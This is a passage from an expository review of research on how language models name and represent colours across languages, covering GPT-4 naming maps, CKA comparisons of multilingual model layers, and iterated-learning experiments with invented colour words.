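| Language | Words on map, people | Words on map, GPT-4 | N, people | N, GPT-4 |
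|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 10 | 11 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| German | 13 | 18 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| Arabic | 18 | 21 | 10.4 | 17.0 |
| Korean | 16 | 24 | 11.6 | 18.1 |

In these four cases, GPT-4 uses more color words in the languages whose speakers use more. Across the whole sample the relationship is much weaker, with a correlation of 0.39, so differences between the groups of speakers account for about 15 percent of the variation in GPT-4's counts. There were only 25 groups, including two for each of three languages, and with so few the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

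GPT-4 nearly always used more color words than people did. On average, 59 percent of the labels overlapped. GPT-4's words were rarer in ordinary text, and in English they included *peach*, *bronze*, *burgundy* and *maroon*. It also varied its answers for a given chip much less than people did. Niedermann and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 learned mainly from written text and lacks a sense of what people need to convey in everyday conversation.

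GPT-4 differs from native speakers in similar ways in several languages. In German, its largest category was *türkis* (turquoise), with 55 chips, but German speakers had no chip for which *türkis* was the most frequent name. They called those colors *grün* (green) or *blau* (blue), which covered 87 and 71 chips for them but only 38 and 42 for GPT-4. In Arabic, GPT-4 used the word for turquoise for 27 chips, and that word is also missing from the human map. The same mistake in English, German and Arabic suggests that GPT-4 used a common set of reference colors, with labels in each language. If it had learned each community's habits separately, we would expect its mistakes to differ more between languages.

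The human maps also help in judging GPT-4's score of 0.54 in Russian. Niedermann and colleagues compared English speakers' map with those of other groups and found scores of 0.70 for Dutch, 0.59 for Italian, 0.55 for Russian and 0.42 for Japanese. The English speakers' map therefore agrees with the Russian speakers' map about as well as GPT-4's Russian map did in the earlier experiment. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but a score of 0.54 clearly isn't enough to show that a model has adopted the Russian categories. A more informative test would be whether GPT-4's Russian map fits the Russian speakers' map better than the English speakers' map. The separate counts for *siniy* and *goluboy* are better evidence than this score.

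Some of the differences between languages come from different forms of the same word. The Japanese map has two regions for the ordinary word for green, of 47 and 29 chips, because the word appears in both phonetic script and Chinese characters. In GPT-4's Arabic map, the masculine and feminine forms of the word for blue likewise appear as two colors. Two halves of the Japanese group agreed with each other at only 0.43, almost exactly as well as the whole group agreed with English speakers. The low agreement with English speakers is therefore weak evidence of how differently Japanese speakers divide the colors.

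### The range of *xanh*

Vietnamese is a useful test because *xanh* has such a wide range. Here GPT-4 came close to the human naming map.

| Word | English equivalent | Chips, people | Chips, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xanh* | green or blue | 148 | 140 |
| *tím* | purple | 47 | 51 |
| *hồng* | pink | 41 | 34 |
| *nâu* | brown | 26 | 15 |
| *vàng* | yellow | 23 | 23 |
| *cam* | orange | 15 | 22 |
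| *xám* | gray | 11 | 0 |
| *đỏ* | red | 10 | 16 |
| *đen* | black | 6 | 9 |
| *trắng* | white | 3 | 12 |
| *lục* | green | 0 | 5 |
| *beige* | beige | 0 | 3 |

*Xanh* is by far the largest category on both maps, with 45 percent of the 330 chips for people and 42 percent for GPT-4. *Green* and *blue* together covered 162 chips in one of the study's groups of English speakers and 171 in the other. The category totals don't show whether people and GPT-4 used *xanh* for the same chips, but they do imply that at least 37 chips must have different names on the two Vietnamese maps. The same calculation for German gives at least 130.

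GPT-4 may have done so much better in Vietnamese because it had learned the range of *xanh* well, but the instructions also left it few alternatives to that word. Vietnamese speakers who want to be specific add another word to *xanh*. Your Vietnamese's *Asking about Color in Vietnamese*, a page for learners, translates *green* as *xanh lá cây*, literally the *xanh* of leaves, and *blue* as *xanh dương* or *xanh da trời*, the *xanh* of the ocean or the sky. The experiment ruled out compounds, and the researchers discarded any answer that contained a space. Vietnamese also has a single word for blue, *lam*, but Omniglot's *Colour words in Vietnamese (màu sắc)* describes it as rarely used.

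German imposes no such limit, since *türkis* is one word. GPT-4 could follow its tendency to make fine distinctions there, so its answers moved further from those of German speakers. In Vietnamese, the same tendency could hardly show among the greens and blues, except in the five chips GPT-4 called *lục*. Jameson and Alvarado's *Differences in Color Naming and Color Salience in Vietnamese and English* used an unconstrained task with human speakers. A similar task would show how often GPT-4 uses *xanh* alone when it can also say "leaf *xanh*".

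The restriction applied to people too, and Vietnamese speakers use *xanh* this widely, so the restriction doesn't make it an artificial category. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 knew roughly how much of the color space *xanh* covers. It gives little reason to think GPT-4 treated green and blue as one kind of color, because it separated them when asked in English.

### Models that receive images

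Niedermann and colleagues showed colors to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, instead of giving it hex codes. It also used more color words than people in nearly every language, so hex codes can't be the only reason for the large vocabulary. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because GPT-4V answered only once per chip, and the researchers therefore couldn't merge its rare words and spelling variants into more common ones, as they had for the other groups.

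In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested six smaller, downloadable models. They showed each model 957 plain color images and asked "What would you call this color?" 100 times per image. This time the models could use phrases such as "light blue". The researchers repeated the experiment in nine other languages and, for each language, counted the names that every model used at least once. They found 22 in Chinese, 21 in English, 13 in Spanish, and between six and nine in each of the others.

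Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal training data. That is plausible, but the count is a poor measure of how many color words the models know. A name drops off the list if even one model never uses it, and, as the researchers acknowledge, the result depends on which models they include. The Italian list has *verde acqua* (aqua green) but not *verde* (green), although green was the color the models named most often in Italian. The six-word French list has no *vert* (green) or *jaune* (yellow). These omissions more likely arose because at least one model answered in an unexpected form or in another language than because it didn't know such common words.

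Their experiment with the InternVL family of models is more helpful for separating naming from perception. Four versions share the same image-processing component but differ in the size of the attached language model. The version with the smallest language model used the 21 common English color names in 73 percent of its answers, a medium-sized one in 60 percent and the largest in 79 percent. The smallest answered "brown" 10 percent of the time, and the medium-sized one 3 percent. The models' naming habits changed even though the image-processing component stayed the same.

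Context has a similar effect within one model. InternVL3 used modifiers such as "light" or "dark" in 54 percent of its answers about a sofa but only 6 percent of its answers about a cube, although the rendered images showed both objects in the same 957 colors. Shading on the surfaces may explain some of the difference. Such differences in naming are not enough to conclude that a model has separate color spaces, whether for different objects or for different languages.

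A more recent experiment suggests that a model can connect color words from different languages to the same visible colors. In *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) showed a model pictures of two shapes in different colors, along with a text that assigned an item to each color, and asked which item went with one of the shapes. To answer, the model had to find the shape's color in the picture and match it to the color word in the text. It chose correctly 99.5 percent of the time when everything was in English. Its lowest accuracy was 90 percent, with the text in Mandarin and the question in Arabic. Guessing would give 50 percent.

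For color words, the high scores are at least as informative as the decline that Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize. The model scored 98.5 percent in Mandarin and 97.5 percent in Arabic when the text and question were in the same language. But all the objects were red, blue, green, yellow, cyan or purple, so the experiment can't show how the model treats shades near a disputed boundary.

### Different names for the same similarities

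Naming experiments are limited as evidence about language-relative categories because the question determines which words the model can use. Marjieh and colleagues listed the words in the question, while Niedermann and colleagues asked in Vietnamese or German and told GPT-4 to answer in that language. Different words would lead to different naming maps even if a system treated the colors the same way in every language.

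A simple program could place six blues on a scale from 1 (darkest) to 6 (lightest). It would store one typical shade for each color word and always answer with the available word whose typical shade is closest.

| Words available | Typical shades | Resulting groups |
|---|---|---|
| *blue* | 3 | 1–6 |
| *siniy*, *goluboy* | 2, 5 | 1–3, 4–6 |
| *dark blue*, *light blue* | 2, 5 | 1–3, 4–6 |

The program has one category in English and two in Russian, so its naming map depends on the language. But shades 3 and 4 are one step apart in both languages, so they are no less similar in Russian. The program also produces the Russian groups in English if the list contains the right phrases, much as English speakers did when they sorted the blues for Winawer and his coauthors.

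GPT-4's naming maps could arise in the same way. In a 2023 draft, Marjieh and colleagues wrote that their naming results supported the idea that language can reshape perception, but the version published in 2024 offers two explanations: that language distorts the model's representation of color, or that each language applies its own names to a shared representation. Niedermann and colleagues go further than their evidence allows when they conclude that GPT-4 "has language-specific color representations". They also say that other tasks, such as similarity judgments, might lead to different conclusions.

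This objection doesn't make the naming results trivial. The program needs typical shades for *siniy* and *goluboy*, and GPT-4 had to learn something equivalent from how Russian speakers write. In Goodman's terms, it learned roughly the words' extensions. A model would need that knowledge to project *xanh* as a Vietnamese speaker might, but it could have it without expecting a newly discovered property of a green thing to hold for a blue one.

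Mylonas and colleagues found more direct signs of a shared set of colors in Claude Sonnet 4, which they tested in August and September 2025. They asked it to translate 138 color names between American English, British English, French and Greek, and from each into Himba. Then they asked for the amounts of red, green and blue light that best represented each translated word. Claude gave mostly identical values for corresponding names. For English *blue*, French *bleu* and Greek *ble*, it gave no red, no green and the maximum blue, although *ble* mainly refers to darker blues.

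The researchers compared Claude's colors with the best examples they had calculated from people's answers. They measured the differences in a color space where they count a distance above 10 as very large.

| Language of the translated word | Average distance from people's best example |
|---|---|
| American English | 16.9 |
| French | 16.9 |
| Greek | 18.6 |
| British English | 19.3 |
| Himba | 28.1 |

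Mylonas and colleagues conclude that Claude applies Western-centered color standards to every language. The extra error for Himba fits this explanation better than the rest of the table does. Claude did no better in British English than in Greek, so a bias towards English speakers can't account for most of the error. Maximum blue with no red or green is the standard definition of *blue* in web design, so Claude may have been giving technical definitions, which don't match how any of these communities use the words.

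The procedure may also have made the answers more uniform. Claude had just translated the words in the same conversation, which could have led it to give *ble* the same values as the word it came from. The test also covered only the best example of each color, not its boundaries.

Outside color, the evidence on how changing the language affects a model is mixed. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared Chinese and English prompts and found that the language did not reliably change how models related concepts to one another. *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) reports that Llama and Qwen adapted their answers on psycholinguistic tasks when the prompt gave them a different linguistic identity, and that Qwen was more sensitive to the language. Such a prompt may lead a model to imitate a Dutch or Chinese speaker, so the effect of language alone is hard to determine.

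A better test for color would keep the hex codes the same and ask about similarity in each language without naming any colors. Marjieh and colleagues asked their similarity questions only in English. If a model rated two blues as less alike when they fell on opposite sides of the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy*, and did so in Russian but not in English, the language would have affected more than the words in its answers. The model might still have used the color names to work out its ratings, as Russian speakers may have done when they matched blue squares. Ratings alone can't rule that out, but examining the vectors the model computes before it answers might.

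## What happens inside multilingual models

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) compared six models' vectors for color descriptions in ten languages, layer by layer. They concluded that models learn similarities among colors that are partly the same in every language but only weakly resemble what people see. In related work on whole sentences, researchers have been asking whether models route meaning through English or through a representation that all languages share.

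### From descriptions to vectors

The main set of descriptions comes from *Color Names Across Languages*, a color-naming study by Kim, Thayer and colleagues (2019). Loyola and colleagues removed invalid entries and languages with very few examples, which left 8,521 descriptions, each paired with the color it named. More than half are in English, and only 164 are in Portuguese. Most are plain, such as "dark green", though one English speaker wrote "shark skin". Speakers of each language chose their own words, so the descriptions aren't translations of one another. According to *Color Names Across Languages*, Korean and Russian have more than one nameable blue among fully saturated screen colors, while Chinese and English do not.

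A second set has 21,364 descriptions in six languages from a color-naming website. These are more fanciful, such as "garden's darkest night" or the Spanish *tierra mojada* (wet earth).

Five of the six models are text-trained: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, plus Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The sixth, PaliGemma 2, also receives images. At each layer, including the input ("layer 0"), the researchers averaged the vectors of all the word pieces in a description. At layer 0, each word piece still has its stored vector, which is the same in every context.

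### Centered kernel alignment

Loyola and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare a model's similarities with those in CIELAB. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. CKA has three steps.

1. Convert the distance *d* between every two colors into a similarity, exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ is the median distance. Identical colors get 1, colors at the median distance get 0.61, and colors twice as far apart get 0.14.
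2. Center the resulting table. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two centered tables, K and L, add up the products, and divide by a number that makes the maximum 1:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Suppose a model reads descriptions of a green, a blue and a red in two languages. Language A has a separate word for each. Language B uses one word for both green and blue, so its descriptions of the green and the blue are identical.

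| Pair | A | A, centered | B | B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green with itself | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Blue with itself | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Red with itself | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Green and blue | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Green and red | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Blue and red | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The last three rows count twice, because the full table lists green with blue and also blue with green. The products add up to 1.08, the squares for A to 1.06 and the squares for B to 1.44, so CKA is 1.08 / √(1.06 × 1.44), or 0.87. Without centering it would be 0.95, since any two tables of positive numbers look somewhat alike. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) shows that the uncentered score can be misleading. In one classification task, it went down as accuracy went up.

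A CKA score of 0.87 is high given that English has separate words for green and blue, while Vietnamese uses *xanh* for both. CKA mostly reflects the large contrasts, here between red and the other two colors, and gives little weight to the boundary between green and blue.

The example also shows why a CKA score needs a baseline. If language B instead had one word for green and red, a poor match with A, the score would still be 0.58. The average score over the three ways of pairing the colors is 0.68, which is the level expected by chance. Researchers can estimate this level for real data by shuffling the colors in one table and recalculating the score.

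### A match that fades after the input

The table shows how well the five text-trained models matched CIELAB on English descriptions from the main set. The two middle columns use a sample of up to 1,000 descriptions. For the last two columns, Loyola and colleagues separated descriptions that contain a basic color term, such as "bright red", from those that don't, such as "dull teal".

| Model | Highest score | Final layer | Highest, with a basic term | Highest, without one |
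|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The scores for Gemma-2-2B in the last two columns come from only 27 descriptions of each kind, but the pattern is the same in the other models, which had thousands.

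According to the study's abstract, the match is best in "intermediate layers", but in this sample every model scored highest at layer 0 or layer 1. At layer 0 the model has not yet processed the description, so the vectors are averages of stored word pieces, much like the older word vectors that Abdou and colleagues used for comparison. Processing mostly made the vectors less like CIELAB. Descriptions without a basic color term are a partial exception, since in several models they matched best at layer 3 or later. That would make sense if a model has to combine *shark* and *skin* before it can represent a gray, but scores of 0.10 or less are weak evidence for this.

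Much of the fourfold advantage of basic color terms might simply come from people repeating the same words for similar colors. Two people who describe similar reds will often both write "red", so their descriptions share a stored vector and look alike at the input. Descriptions like "shark skin" and "wet pavement" share no words, even when they refer to similar grays. As with the linear map from word vectors to CIELAB, even arbitrary word vectors would therefore produce some match. Loyola and colleagues checked that random vectors score near zero, but a random vector for each whole description would also remove the repetition. Giving each *word* a random vector would be a better control.

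A score of 0.2 or 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest score the descriptions allow. No description can convey an exact shade, so even a person with perfect color vision who received only the words would score well below 1. One could estimate this limit by replacing each description with the average color that people use it for, then comparing those averages with the true colors. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much of a "weakly perceptual" result is due to the models and how much is due to the descriptions.

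The decline in later layers is easier to interpret. A model's last layers prepare it to predict the next word, and the word after "dark green" depends only partly on the shade. Loyola and colleagues suggest that this is why these layers discard perceptual detail. But color information may still be there and no longer dominate the average vector. GPT-4 gave humanlike ratings of color similarity when asked, so the information can evidently reach a model's output.

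*From Monolingual to Bilingual* found the opposite pattern for other properties of words. In deeper layers of a large Llama model, a simple classifier could more easily detect whether a word was pleasant and whether an invented word sounded round or spiky. That model had been asked about these properties, while the models in the color study were given only descriptions. This difference may be enough to explain why color information faded in their deeper layers.

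Loyola and colleagues argue that the match with CIELAB has practical consequences. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors from different layers for color tasks such as telling warm colors from cool ones. Classifiers using Mistral's layer 6 vectors reached 96.7 percent accuracy. The researchers say Mistral's match with CIELAB peaks at that layer, but their own tables show the peak at the input. The most prominent correlation between the match and accuracy, 0.70, comes from Llama's layers on the website descriptions. Its p-value of 0.035 implies about nine data points, and neighboring layers aren't independent, because each builds on the last.

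That was one of 120 correlations, covering four measures of the match, five tasks and six combinations of model and data. Of these, 15 (12.5 percent) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about six, so there may be a real relationship, but it is much less regular than "geometry predicts task performance" suggests. A classifier could also learn to put "blue" with the cool colors without using the spacing between blue and green.

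### Do the similarities agree across languages?

To measure cross-lingual congruence, Loyola and colleagues took colors that speakers of both languages in a pair had described, made a table of similarities for each language, and calculated CKA between the tables. High congruence would support a view like Quine's, in which many vocabularies share one underlying spacing of colors. These are the averages over language pairs.

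| Model | Input | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Congruence is highest at the input and lower at the output in every model, but the pattern across the layers in between varies. In Gemma-2-9B, it falls to 0.13 halfway through and then recovers most of the loss. Loyola and colleagues attribute the general decline to later layers specializing in each language's grammar and naming habits, which would not by itself explain a recovery.

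The input scores are the least convincing evidence of a universal color structure. Spanish and Portuguese speakers both write *azul* for blue and *verde* for green, and one Portuguese speaker in the study wrote the English word "navy". Words with the same spelling usually have the same stored vectors, so the model would start with similar tables for these languages even if it encoded nothing about color. Shared spelling can't explain agreement between Korean and Russian, which use different scripts. Separate averages for language pairs with and without a common script would show how much shared spelling matters.

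Agreement between the speakers could also produce congruence in any pair of languages. If English speakers call two shades "blue" and French speakers call both "bleu", the shades will look alike in both tables, whatever vectors the model has for the two words. Conversely, a model trained on Russian text, which uses *siniy* and *goluboy* for two different blues, will probably give them different vectors. In both cases, the people who wrote the descriptions sorted the colors, so agreement across languages is a finding about people, which the World Color Survey had already established.

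Chance is a more technical concern, but possibly the most serious. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that standard CKA gives high scores even to unrelated random data when there are many dimensions and few items. For *n* items and two sets of random vectors with *p* and *q* dimensions, the expected score is approximately

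*pq* / √[(*p*² + (*n*+1)*p*) × (*q*² + (*n*+1)*q*)]

The table applies this formula to random 50-dimensional vectors, a rough stand-in for a model's vectors, whose thousands of numbers largely vary together.

| Comparison | Chance score, 50 colors | Chance score, 1,000 colors |
|---|---|---|
| Two languages (50 dimensions each) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| One language and CIELAB (50 and 3 dimensions) | 0.17 | 0.01 |

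Loyola and colleagues do not report how many colors they matched for each pair of languages, or what congruence would be after shuffling. They probably matched few, because the counts of distinct colors in the ten languages add up to 8,083, and the main set has 7,107 distinct colors. If only identical colors counted as a match, each pair of languages had between 22 and 108 matches on average. With so few matches, much of a congruence score of 0.3 to 0.7 could be due to chance.

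One of the study's checks shows this inflation. When the researchers reduced the English set to 122 descriptions, the final-layer match with CIELAB rose by 0.05 to 0.07 in all five text-trained models. Using fewer descriptions can't make a model's color vectors more accurate. The match still declined after the input, so Loyola and colleagues are right that sample size doesn't explain the decline, but the scores depend on the sample.

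This weakens the contrast central to their conclusion. They compare congruence, which ranges from about 0.15 to 0.7, with the match to CIELAB, which ranges from 0 to 0.2, and infer that the models' color structure is more universal than perceptual. But chance contributes much more to the congruence scores than to the CIELAB match, because a model's vectors have more dimensions than CIELAB and there are fewer colors to compare.

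Loyola and colleagues attribute the decline to layers losing color structure as they compress information. They found that both measures are higher in layers with a higher effective rank, meaning that the vectors vary in more independent directions (correlations between 0.76 and 0.99). But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the chance level of CKA to the effective number of dimensions, so compression would lower the scores even if the color structure stayed the same.

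In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examine Huh and colleagues' evidence that text and image models converge as they grow. They shuffled the items many times, recalculated the scores, and counted only the amount by which the original scores exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall measures such as CKA disappeared, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbors remained. Comparing nearest neighbors would also be useful for color, because the disputed boundaries lie between neighboring shades.

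The color scores can't establish how large cross-lingual congruence is, but better-controlled experiments with sentences make it likely that some of it is real.

### English words in the middle layers

The suspicion that models "think in English" comes largely from an experiment in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) on Llama-2, a family of models trained on text that was about 90 percent English. Wendler and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which computes next-word probabilities from the vectors of earlier layers as well as the last, to see which word each layer was closest to.

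In one task, the prompt contained four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur*. The model's final layer correctly favored the Chinese word for flower, but its middle layers favored the English word *flower*, which did not appear in the prompt. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, no language stood out through layer 40, English led from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese led in the last ten.

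Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to others because English dominated the training. They don't think the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. Most of what a middle-layer vector contains has no bearing on the choice of the next word, and the logit lens can't detect that part.

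Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested this idea on ordinary text and on models with different training. Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, reversed the pattern. When it processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, showed no clear tendency toward one language. So the tendency seems to follow whichever language dominates the training data, which matters for whose color categories a model carries. It can also involve more than one language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a similar lens to a model processing English recordings with English instructions, and found that 52.6 percent of the leading words were English and 38.5 percent Chinese.

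Wu and colleagues also measured how similar a model's vectors were for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, then subtracted the average similarity of mismatched sentences. The difference was largest in the middle layers of all the models, including BLOOM, so a shared representation doesn't seem to need a dominant language. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that shared representations have also formed in models trained without any English.

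When measuring how similar a model's vectors are for translated sentences, it is important to subtract the similarity between unrelated sentences, because vectors in the middle layers are more alike in general. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that Finnish sentences had middle-layer vectors similar to those of their English translations, but also, to a lesser extent, to those of random English sentences.

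*Shared Doubt* (2026) finds no consensus among researchers on whether models map other languages onto a dominant language or onto regions not specific to any language. It cites a 2025 study that found no consistently dominant language in the middle layers.

### Swapping a skirt for a mill

A model doesn't necessarily use similar vectors in the same way. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, tested this by changing vectors in EuroLLM, a model trained mainly on European languages. In one example, EuroLLM was translating the Estonian word for *skirt* into French. They replaced its vector for *skirt* with the average of the vectors it had computed for *mill* when translating from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. The model then produced *moulin*, French for mill, although neither of those translations involved French or Estonian.

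In EuroLLM, a concept averaged over several languages could be inserted and used in another language. Across 256 pairs of concepts, this usually worked as well as asking for the translation directly, or better, and it also worked early in training. The averages would probably have been useless if the model had a separate concept of a mill, for example, for each language. How well a language fitted the shared concepts depended on how much of the training text was in that language.

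Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave a small Llama model 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and calculated the average vector for each language. At the first, middle and last layers, 98 or 99 percent of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. They conclude that language organizes the vectors throughout the model, including in the layers that others had called language-neutral.

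Both results can be true. If every Spanish sentence were shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the Spanish sentences would form a separate cluster, but the distances among them would stay the same and could still match the distances among the French ones. The shift would barely affect CKA, which depends on the similarities within each language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers changed the language and the concept independently, and the results suggest that a model represents both.

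Even perfect congruence would not show that two languages share a representation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with separate models, each trained on a single language. For matched sentences in 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA between two such models was 0.70, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. For individual words within the sentences, it was 0.36, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. The models share no parameters, so the agreement must come from similarities in what people write.

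Zhou and colleagues rotated the English model's vectors to line up with the German model's and inserted them into the German model, which then usually gave the English model's answer to a question about a capital city. Separate models can evidently develop similar structures when they learn from communities that write about the same world. The same could well be true of color, but these experiments didn't test it.

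### Where color fits and where it doesn't

Both the color results and the research on sentences show differences between languages increasing in the final layers, but they disagree about the early and middle layers. For sentences, *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that a modified form of CKA rises smoothly toward the middle layers of standard models and then declines. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also finds that translations stand out most from unrelated sentences in the middle layers. Color congruence is highest at the start and, in Gemma-2-9B, almost vanishes in the middle, where a shared space should be clearest.

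Color may be unusual, but differences in method could produce the same contrast. A sentence's meaning emerges only as the layers combine its words. The English color descriptions average about two words and the Chinese ones one, so much of their meaning is available from the start. Several of the sentence studies also compare translations with unrelated sentences, while the congruence scores have no such baseline. Zhou and colleagues note that a few components with very large variation can dominate CKA, which might explain a sudden dip and recovery. Shuffling the matched colors at every layer would show whether the scores hide a peak in the middle layers.

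A model may also process two languages differently and still produce similar vectors. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Qwen model on matching English and Chinese statements about causes and effects. The model gave more weight to subjects and opening words such as "once" in Chinese, and to verbs in English. But when it answered correctly, its vectors were very similar in both languages. By analogy, a model could process *xanh* and *green* differently and still end up with the same similarities among the colors.

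The evidence for shared concepts comes mainly from words that correspond well across languages. Wendler and colleagues chose mostly nouns with a one-word equivalent in English, such as *flower*, and Körner and colleagues used only nouns. Even these words didn't always match in meaning. EuroLLM translated French *femme* as "woman" where the word list had "wife", and some of the apparent improvements from inserting a vector came from the model switching to another sense of the same word. Such mismatches would be normal for *xanh*, which covers both green and blue. A model with shared concepts that translates *flower* perfectly might have a single concept for *xanh*, or it might have separate concepts for green and blue and connect *xanh* to both.

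## How models extend invented color words

A model has seen ordinary color words applied to many things, so its use of them reveals little about how it would extend a new category. An invented word has no history of use, so a model that learns that a few chips are *tovo* can extend the word to other chips only by treating some of them as the same kind. *Evolution and compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025; revised 2026) uses invented words in this way, which makes its experiment the closest existing test of projection in models.

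The test is imperfect because a model, like the Berinmo speakers who learned to sort chips, could learn which chips share a label without expecting them to share anything else. But Quine's child learning *green* has to make the same sort of guess about which things the word covers.

### Naming the chips in English

Imel and Zaslavsky first checked how well 39 models used English color words. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. For each of the 330 color chips, a model received the chip's sRGB values, three numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much red, green and blue light a screen emits. It then had to choose from fourteen names, the eleven basic terms plus *peach*, *lavender* and *maroon*.

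Many models failed, and those trained only to predict text often produced maps with no coherent categories. Larger models with instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) usually did better. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English speakers' naming map, but no model matched it exactly.

Some of the failures may have had little to do with color. Imel and Zaslavsky tested saved versions of the Olmo 2 model from different points in its training. Its match with English color categories improved only slightly during the main stage, which covered up to six trillion words and pieces of words. The match then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage, whose data included examples of instructions and answers. Olmo had probably learned the categories during the main stage and then learned to use them to answer questions in the second.

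The instruction-tuned version of Olmo produced a color map that looked more like that of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language in the World Color Survey, than that of English. So did a small Qwen model that received the colors as images. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have humanlike color categories even when they fail to reproduce the English ones. But the survey includes so many languages that a map with a few broad, connected categories has a good chance of resembling one of them. The models also answered in English and had probably read very little Mayoruna. So the resemblance is better evidence that some ways of dividing colors are easy to arrive at than that the models adopted one community's categories.

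### Thirteen generations of learners

The experiment with invented words is modeled on one with people. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, used iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous person's answers. They arranged 390 people from the Berkeley area into 30 chains of 13. Each person saw some color chips labeled using two to six invented words, then used those words to label all 330 chips. A random sample of these answers became the examples for the next person.

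In 20 of the chains, the first person's examples had random labels. The maps soon became more regular, and from the fourth generation on, they differed from the survey's languages no more than those languages differed from each other. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* reports that in chains with three words, the final categories were dark, light and red. Rotating the final maps around the hue circle made them match the survey's languages less closely, so the match didn't come only from neighboring chips sharing a label.

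All the participants spoke English, so they might have relied on English categories. To test this, Xu and colleagues asked nine more people to sort the chips into *black*, *white*, *red*, *green*, *yellow* and *blue*. They compared the maps using the variation of information, a measure of the distance between two maps C and C′:

VI = H(C) + H(C′) − 2 × I(C; C′)

H(C) is the entropy of a map, the average number of bits needed to specify a chip's category. I(C; C′) is the number of bits that a chip's category on one map reveals about its category on the other. Identical maps have a distance of 0. The final maps from the chains were farther from the nine English maps than the English maps were from each other, so Xu and colleagues concluded that people hadn't simply applied the English categories.

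This control shows that people didn't reproduce all six English categories, but they could still have merged them. Suppose the six categories are equally large, so that an English map has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Someone with only two invented words could use one for everything she calls white, red or yellow and the other for everything she calls black, green or blue. Her map has an entropy of 1 bit, and the English map determines it completely, so I(C; C′) is also 1 bit. The distance between the two maps is 1 + 2.58 − 2 = 1.58 bits, although she based every answer on an English category. Of the 20 chains with random starts, 16 had fewer than six words. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would need speakers of many different languages.

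### The same chains with models

Imel and Zaslavsky replaced each person with a fresh run of a model. A chain worked like this:

1. They paired randomly chosen chips with invented words such as *Tovo*, *Feglu* and *Mib*, using six times as many chips as words. For chains with two to six words, they took these pairs from the human experiment.
2. They gave the model the pairs as a list. Each line contained a chip's three sRGB values, which the prompt called "features", and its label. The prompt never mentioned color.
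3. The model labeled all 330 chips one at a time, in random order. Each question came with the full list of examples and the model's ten most recent answers.
4. A random sample of the model's answers became the list for the next generation. This continued for up to 13 generations, or until two maps in a row used a single word for everything.

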